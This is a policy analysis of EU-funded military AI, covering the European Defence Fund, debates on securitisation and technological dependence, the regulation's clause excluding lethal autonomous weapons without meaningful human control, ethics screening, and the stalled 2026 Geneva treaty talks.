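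The Commission is open about the Fund. It publishes the calls and the winning projects, and the Fund's defence purpose is written into the regulation. The Commission's AI strategy can fairly be said to have "sidelined" military AI, provided the word does not suggest secrecy. Defence also remains mainly a matter for national governments, which is a legal reason for keeping military AI separate.

*What does military Artificial Intelligence tell us about the European Union's actorness?* summarises an earlier article in which Lingevicius went further and described the EU as a "Military Power Europe". He based this definition on how EU institutions discuss military AI, including their desire for advanced capabilities and readiness for future battlefields. These discussions are good evidence of ambition but weaker evidence of power, because the EU has no army to use the technology.

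### Is this securitisation?

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat so that unusual measures or spending seem justified. The political scientists Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed the strict version of the theory, whose conditions Lingevicius (2025) explains in his dissertation *Fortifying Digital Europe*. Political leaders must name a threat to something that has to survive, such as a state or a people. They must then use the urgency of that threat to justify extraordinary measures, which may restrict rights or give the authorities more control.

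Some of the language fits, since Borrell spoke of survival and the insecurity frame presents other countries' military AI as a threat. But the Fund itself fits badly, because it rests on an ordinary law for industry and research, and its yearly cycle is far too slow for an emergency measure. Paying for military research from the common budget changed what the EU funds, and one could call that extraordinary in itself, but it did not require anyone to suspend the normal rules.

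The EU's 2025 loan scheme for arms purchases is a better candidate. The governments adopted it under a treaty article meant for emergencies, which doesn't require a vote in the Parliament. But they were responding mainly to the threat from Russia's war against Ukraine, not to dependence on foreign technology or a race for AI.

For the EU's civilian AI policy, Lingevicius prefers the concept of "riskification", from the political scientist Olaf Corry. It distinguishes an immediate threat, which calls for defence, from a risk, which is a possible future harm usually managed through a long-term programme. The concept fits the AI Act well, since the law sorts uses of AI by how risky they are, and it also fits the fear of uncontrolled automation. It does not fit the Fund, which exists to build military capability rather than to reduce a danger from the technology.

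The Fund is therefore best described as "industrial policy in security language", but that language can still do harm. In his dissertation, Lingevicius notes that the EU first treated cybersecurity as an economic matter for the single market and only later built a comprehensive security policy around it. He also cites a study of Frontex, the EU's border agency, which found that talk of risk had led to "incremental normalization" without any declared emergency. Csernatoni raised a similar concern in *Is Europe Ready for AI-Driven War?*, an early 2026 episode of Carnegie's podcast Europe Inside Out. She said that Ukraine develops weapons very quickly because its existence is at stake, but "Europe is not at war", and practices borrowed from Ukraine could become normal without the necessary legal safeguards.

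### Is dependence a framing or a fact?

In the policy brief *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward*, Calcara (2023) compares the EU's and NATO's programmes for emerging technologies such as AI, robotics and quantum computing, and asks what would help Europe produce useful military technology. He shares some of Csernatoni's scepticism about hype, noting that recent wars in Libya, Syria and Ukraine suggest these technologies have not revolutionised warfare. But he accepts that mastering them could bring real advantages.

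His argument rests on how companies innovate. In the industrial age, a large firm might invent new products in its own laboratories, as Bell Labs did, or coordinate a chain of specialised suppliers. Software develops more through constant exchange among large companies, start-ups, users and open-source communities, whose members share their code freely. In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control around 60% of the market, yet they depend on open-source work they do not own. The arms industry is much more closed, with a few large contractors dealing mainly with government procurement agencies.

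Calcara draws two recommendations from this. The first is to reward large arms contractors for working with small firms, for instance by giving more money to those that bring the same small firm into several projects or pay for its research. The Fund already gives bonuses for including small firms, but he thinks bringing together the right partners matters more. He is wary of governments picking winners, since a chosen company may prefer to work alone. His second recommendation is to involve soldiers at every stage, because they know which problems need solving. He notes that this is harder in the EU because the Fund has an industrial rather than a defence basis. He suggests giving the EU Military Committee, or officers seconded to the European Defence Agency, a larger role in choosing projects.

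Calcara has since written about the technological basis of European autonomy amid competition between the United States and China (Calcara, Zaccagnini and Teer, 2025). His other recent work covers cloud computing, 5G networks and semiconductors.

This approach treats dependence mainly as a material fact, in that somebody else owns the data centre or makes the chip. Recent policy research supports this view. A June 2026 brief by IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, finds that Europe's own supply in AI and computing is weakest in the areas with the highest strategic stakes. Wolf (2026), in *EU Strategic Autonomy Radar*, proposes an index to track Europe's control of key technologies, which would make it possible to check whether the EU is reducing its dependence or only talking about it.

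Csernatoni (2022) focuses on why officials treat a given dependence as a security problem at all. Europe has relied on American software for decades, and for most of that time few people considered it a danger. That view changed partly because the politics around it changed. Even someone building an index of supply has to judge which suppliers would fail Europe in a crisis.

Dependence is therefore both a fact and a framing, and Calcara and Csernatoni are closer than their methods suggest. The book they edited together covers both interests and framings. They disagree mainly about what can go wrong. In Calcara's account, the EU could have the right goal but miss it by giving companies the wrong incentives, while Csernatoni's concern is that it could succeed in building the technology without ever having debated whether security should be the goal. E-International Relations' *Europe's Risky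 Quest for Technological Autonomy* (2025) raises a related economic concern, warning that the search for resilience will end in economic loss if security keeps crowding out economic reasoning.

### From criticism to strategy

By 2026, Csernatoni was writing about dependence in terms much closer to Calcara's. In *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech*, a commentary published in June 2026, she argues that the EU is spending quickly on military technology without saying what kind of war it is preparing for or what political limits it wants to keep. She considers its flagship projects for drones, the eastern border, missile defence and satellites necessary, but says that a defensive posture does not amount to a strategy.

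She writes that "by some estimates" about 80% of the EU's digital infrastructure comes from abroad and most of the foundational AI models in use are not European. She does not say whose estimates these are or what they measure, and a share of spending could differ a lot from a share of equipment or services. The kind of import also matters, because a cable bought from a foreign company keeps working if relations worsen, but a cloud provider can cut off access. The figure is best read as a sign that dependence is large.

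She argues that Europe needs leverage, so that it can keep operating and making its own decisions when a supplier imposes conditions or withdraws. She considers complete self-sufficiency neither affordable nor desirable. In her view, the EU should work out where it needs its own computing power and AI models for sensitive tasks, and where trusted partners are the better option. She therefore favours the less expensive form of technological sovereignty for most purposes and full control for a few.

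She also wants "strategic conversion", her term for the ability to move innovations between civilian and military use in both directions. This is in tension with her older concern about blurring the two. She tries to reconcile them by asking for limits, so that the EU does not turn "every start-up, lab, and data space into a defense asset", but she does not say what the limits should be or who would enforce them.

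In 2022 Csernatoni analysed how the language of sovereignty brought security thinking into technology policy. She now uses that language herself to say what Europe needs. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) already called for more investment, European digital infrastructure and rules for dual-use AI. Russia's war and growing distrust between Europe and the United States probably explain part of the change. On the podcast, she appeared to accept that Europe has to rearm.

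Part of it, however, comes from the difference between academic articles and policy advice. In 2021, a year before her critique appeared, she warned that Europe would be exposed to "global tech wars" unless it promoted home-grown technology, and wondered whether the reduced Fund was large enough to help.

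## What does EU-funded military AI mean for arms control and ethics?

The EU's first payments for military research included one for drone swarms, groups of vehicles that coordinate among themselves so that one person can direct many at once. The European Defence Agency's *Unmanned Heterogeneous Swarm of Sensor Platforms (EuroSWARM)* reports that in October 2016 a team led by Cranfield University in Britain, with partners in France, Sweden and Greece, received about €0.5 million for a year's work on swarms of sensors. A swarm that only watches raises few new legal questions, but if it carries weapons, someone has to settle whether a person or the software decides to attack.

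### Where AI appears in the Fund

*Weaponizing Innovation?* (Csernatoni, 2023) follows AI projects from those early swarms through the two precursor programmes to the EDF. The projects soon became much larger. Leonardo had 42 partners from 15 member states in Ocean2020, the naval surveillance project (European Defence Agency, *Open Cooperation for European mAritime awareNess (OCEAN2020)*). The ARTUS project built a small swarm of ground vehicles to carry loads and keep watch for infantry platoons (European Defence Agency, 2023).

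The first EDF calls, in 2021, produced four projects on AI, covering satellite images, cyber defence, language technology and better AI methods for military use. Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects* puts their combined funding at about €25.6 million. That is roughly 2% of the money awarded in that round, but AI's total share was probably larger. EICACS, a €75 million project from the same round, aims to let crewed aircraft and drones fight together, which is hard to imagine without AI. Defense News' *EU pumps over 1 billion into defense R&D* (2026) highlighted STRATUS, an AI system to protect drone swarms from cyberattacks.

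The published spending categories don't show how much the Fund spends on AI in total. IEU Monitoring notes that the Fund sets no fixed budget for any one technology. The closest category is "information superiority", for which the European Commission (2025) expects to use more than 10% of the budget. But that category also includes a high-altitude surveillance project, and it leaves out the AI inside a fighter aircraft or a ground robot, which counts under air or ground combat.

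### The exclusion clause, phrase by phrase

The European Parliament and Council set two limits in Article 10(6) of the Fund's regulation. The Fund may not support technology that international law already prohibits. It also may not pay for work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own, if the weapons lack "the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" during "strikes against humans".

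*The European Defence Fund: autonomous weapons and the EU budget* (2024) traces how the Fund's rules on autonomous weapons were drafted. Anna Turek, a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament, wrote the paper in a personal capacity for Article 36, an organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons. The Commission's original proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in its preamble. The Parliament added a binding exclusion, and the negotiators then made important changes to its wording.

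The Parliament had wanted to exclude weapons "without meaningful human control". The final text excludes only those without the *possibility* of such control, so a weapon with a manual mode could qualify for a grant even if soldiers will usually leave it on automatic. This wording has a practical reason, since engineers can build in a way for people to intervene but cannot make an army use it.

**"Meaningful human control"** is the standard that people must keep real control over the selection and attack of targets, but the regulation does not define it. Military lawyers often distinguish weapons that need a person's approval for each attack ("human in the loop"), weapons that a supervisor can stop ("on the loop") and weapons that act alone ("out of the loop"). A weapon that finds and attacks people with nobody able to intervene clearly fails the test. A supervised weapon is harder to judge,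 because a supervisor with two seconds to react may have no real chance to stop it. In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, Csernatoni (2024) writes that speed, complexity and opacity can make human control increasingly meaningless.

In the phrase "selection and engagement decisions", selection means choosing the target and engagement means attacking it. The phrase is most naturally read as requiring that people be able to control both. But the clause concerns weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, even if the officers using it approve nearly everything it suggests.

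The Fund's ban on funding autonomous weapons applies only to "strikes against humans", so it can still pay for a weapon that attacks drones or radar stations entirely on its own. The Parliament's first version covered "individual targets", without limiting them to humans. It is unclear whether destroying a tank with its crew inside counts as a strike against humans.

The Fund can still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes", though the regulation does not define "defensive". This exception matters for defensive systems that might kill people, such as one that fires at crewed aircraft. A ship's defence against missiles, where a person may be too slow to respond, would be eligible without the exception because the Fund's restriction on autonomous weapons concerns only strikes against humans.

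The clause applies only to the EU's money. A government can still pay for an excluded weapon from its own budget. It could even use navigation or swarming software in that weapon that a company developed with an EDF grant, provided the company was not developing the excluded weapon at the time.

### Who checks the projects?

Ethics screening begins with a self-assessment, in which applicants answer questions on subjects ranging from human embryonic stem cells to AI. According to Turek, applicants proposing military AI must explain which functions of a weapon will be automatic and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the system advises people, applicants must also explain how those people will keep meaningful control. The questionnaire therefore covers the targeting software that the exclusion clause probably does not apply to.

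The Commission and outside experts then screen proposals for serious ethical issues and assess the difficult ones more fully. The Commission can write conditions into the grant agreement, and it must reject any proposal it finds ethically unacceptable. It recruits the experts through defence ministries, other government bodies, research institutes, universities, business associations and arms companies. At least some must have recognised expertise in defence ethics, and none may work on a case where they have a conflict of interest. The regulation does not list humanitarian or arms-control organisations as sources of experts, though some of their specialists might qualify through a university.

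In May 2024 ENAAT, the network against the arms trade, asked the Commission for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects from the first two rounds. The Commission treated this as a request for four general documents, one of which was already public, and refused to release the other three. ENAAT appealed, and in August the Commission's Secretariat-General ordered their release. Pere Brunet (2024) describes the case in *The European Defence Fund: The Opaque Use of Public Funds*, a report for the Centre Delàs, a peace research centre in Barcelona. Brunet found little in the documents beyond lists of treaties and references.

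Brunet calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". That goes further than the evidence, since ENAAT did not obtain the completed forms or the experts' reports on them. Brunet also finds it suspicious that the Commission excluded no companies in the 2021 round, but perhaps none met the legal grounds for exclusion. The complaint about secrecy is much stronger. The regulation requires the procedures to be "as transparent as possible". Some of the assessment material has to stay confidential, because a full account of how a weapon chooses targets would help an enemy to evade it. But that is no reason to hide how many proposals went to a full assessment, how many the Commission rejected and what kinds of conditions it imposed.

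Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations, argue that experts help to set norms for military AI indirectly, through what they treat as normal and acceptable in their work. On this view, ethics reviewers help to shape the standards they apply. If they repeatedly accept a supervisor with a stop button as "meaningful" control, companies will learn to design for that, and it may become the standard without a public decision by any parliament. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require the reviewers' decisions, which the Commission does not publish.

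### How the clause would apply to a naval swarm

SWAT-SHOAL, a research project from the 2022 call, shows how much the application of the exclusion clause depends on a project's details. The European Commission's *SWAT-SHOAL* (2023) describes a concept for crewed and uncrewed naval vehicles that work together on underwater missions "against moving subsurface threats". This description could cover either following a submarine or sinking it. The table applies the exclusion clause to four hypothetical versions of such a swarm.

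| What the swarm does | Would the clause exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Finds a submarine and reports its position | No, because it is not a weapon |
| Attacks an uncrewed underwater vehicle on its own | No, because the target is not human |
| Proposes an attack on a crewed submarine for an officer to approve or refuse | No, if the officer has the time and information to make a real decision |
| Attacks a crewed submarine when nobody can intervene | Only if this counts as a strike against humans and the defensive exception does not apply |

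The last two cases are hard to separate underwater. Radio signals travel badly through water, so a submerged vehicle can lose contact with its operator just when it finds a target. An engineer could design it to wait for permission, which would keep a person in control but might let the target escape. The engineer could instead let an officer authorise, before the vehicle dives, an attack on any submarine in a certain area. Ethics reviewers would have to answer questions such as whether this earlier decision gives the officer meaningful control over the attack.

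The regulation is also slightly unclear about whether the clause covers research. The clause excludes "actions for the development" of certain weapons, but the regulation elsewhere separates "research actions", such as SWAT-SHOAL, from "development actions". Turek assumes that the clause covers both, which is probably right because it appears among the rules common to both kinds of project. But the clause is difficult to apply to early research, when nobody has yet decided what weapon, if any, the technology will become.

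### A precedent for a treaty?

Turek regards the clause as a step forward for arms control, calling the regulation the first binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. All 27 member states voted for it. Some had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks, or argued that special rules for autonomous weapons aimed at people were unnecessary or unworkable. Turek thinks other countries can now point out that these governments have accepted both ideas in law.

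Turek also notes that the regulation bans funding for some weapons and sets conditions for the rest, a "two-tier" approach that many supporters of a treaty want. Another argument is that legislators would not have added the second exclusion if they had thought existing international law was enough. That may be true, but legislators also add specific rules to remove doubt or to reassure the public.

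The unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. The governments were voting on a fund worth about €8 billion, and a government that disliked the clause would hardly have rejected the whole law over it. They also gave up very little, because each could still develop any lawful weapon with its own money, a freedom that a treaty would take away. The vote does show that these governments can accept the wording, which makes it harder for them to call it unworkable. Turek's most useful proposal is for EDF officials to explain to treaty negotiators how they apply the test. The negotiators would learn more from real decisions, even with the secret details removed, than from the clause.

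Turek does not consider the clause sufficient. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, whereas the Fund can support such weapons if meaningful human control is possible.

### Csernatoni's objection and the gap in the AI Act

In 2023, Csernatoni looked beyond autonomous weapons and warned that bringing AI into defence across the EU "legitimizes a specific geopolitical and militaristic imaginary of innovation". By this she means that people come to see military strength as a natural purpose of new technology. She thought this might conflict with the EU's promise of responsible and "human-centric" AI. She also warned that the EU's projects could remain disconnected without a common strategy.

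It is hard to show that the grants themselves have this effect. Governments and companies had their own reasons to want military AI, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave them a much stronger one. The Fund's defenders can also reply that it attaches an ethics review and a ban to work that governments might otherwise have funded without either. Csernatoni's point about the missing strategy is better supported. The EU decides project by project what to fund, and the exclusion clause rules out only an extreme case. In 2024 she pointed out that military AI also includes surveillance, logistics, battle management and advice to commanders, where mistakes can kill people even though the decision to fire isn't automated.

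The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, does not fill this gap, because it exempts systems made or used exclusively for military purposes. Governments justify the exemption by their right to protect national security. Csernatoni finds this argument increasingly weak, because the effects of military AI cross borders and the Fund shows that governments can cooperate on defence technology when they want to. The Fund supports her case less than she suggests, because governments readily cooperate when they receive money and keep control of their weapons, while accepting common limits on those weapons would be a much greater sacrifice.

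She proposes that the EU adopt a framework for dual-use and military AI with levels of risk like those in the AI Act. A system that schedules repairs might face light rules, while one that recommends targets would face strict ones. She repeated the call for dual-use rules in 2025. She also wants an EU strategy to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and wants Europe to do more to build international coalitions for responsible military AI. The framework would cover many more systems than the exclusion clause does, but it would be hard to enforce because armed forces would have to let somebody inspect their most secret software. A voluntary code, or conditions on EU grants and loans, would be easier to agree on than a military AI Act.

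### Do existing laws already do the job?

Humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. These duties would apply to EU-funded weapons as they do to any others. One argument is that the Fund does not need a full code of military ethics because the governments that buy and use the weapons remain responsible.

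In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design IV* (2026), Gerald Mako gives a favourable account of how engineers in Europe can turn legal duties into features such as a record of each decision, a minimum accuracy for identifying targets, or an automatic abort when the system is uncertain. Mako argues that national reviews and EDF conditions together make such work a contractual requirement for companies that want EU money. That overstates the regulation, which requires projects to comply with the law but does not prescribe any of these features.

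Mako also identifies problems with the reviews. Software can change after lawyers have approved it, some effects of a swarm appear only in real operations, and countries in a joint project may apply different legal standards. When an autonomous system kills a civilian, it may be unclear whether the commander, the operator or the manufacturer is responsible. Existing law does restrain EU-funded weapons, but no treaty specifies how much control a person must keep over an attack, so that disputed question remains open.

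### The failed treaty talks and the next funding law

Governments had a chance to settle that question in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, but the convention works by consensus. Magnus Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

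The result sets back Turek's hope that the EU clause would help produce a treaty. European governments accepted "meaningful human control", but this gave Russia and the United States no reason to accept it. Løvold thinks supporters must pursue a treaty outside the convention. The clause may be more useful there, because no single country could veto the text.

The failure also affects the Fund directly. According to its preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, the eligibility of new weapons should follow developments in international law. A treaty ban on autonomous weapons that target people could therefore have tightened the Fund's rules without a new vote in Brussels. Without one, any tightening will probably have to come from the EU itself.

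The EU amended the Fund's regulation in December 2025 but left the exclusion clause and the ethics screening unchanged. The amendment admitted Ukraine and let governments transfer some of their regional development money into the Fund. That money can cover up to 100% of the cost of a prototype, compared with a basic rate of 20% for ordinary EDF grants.

These rules could still disappear after 2027. The Commission's proposal for a European Competitiveness Fund, set out in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)555*, would repeal the whole EDF regulation and create a new programme for defence research. The Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026) records that governments adopted a partial negotiating position in June 2026. The new programme will have an exclusion only if the final law contains one. Legislators who want a stricter rule could delete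 the words "the possibility for" from the old clause, which would bring it closer to what the Parliament first asked for.
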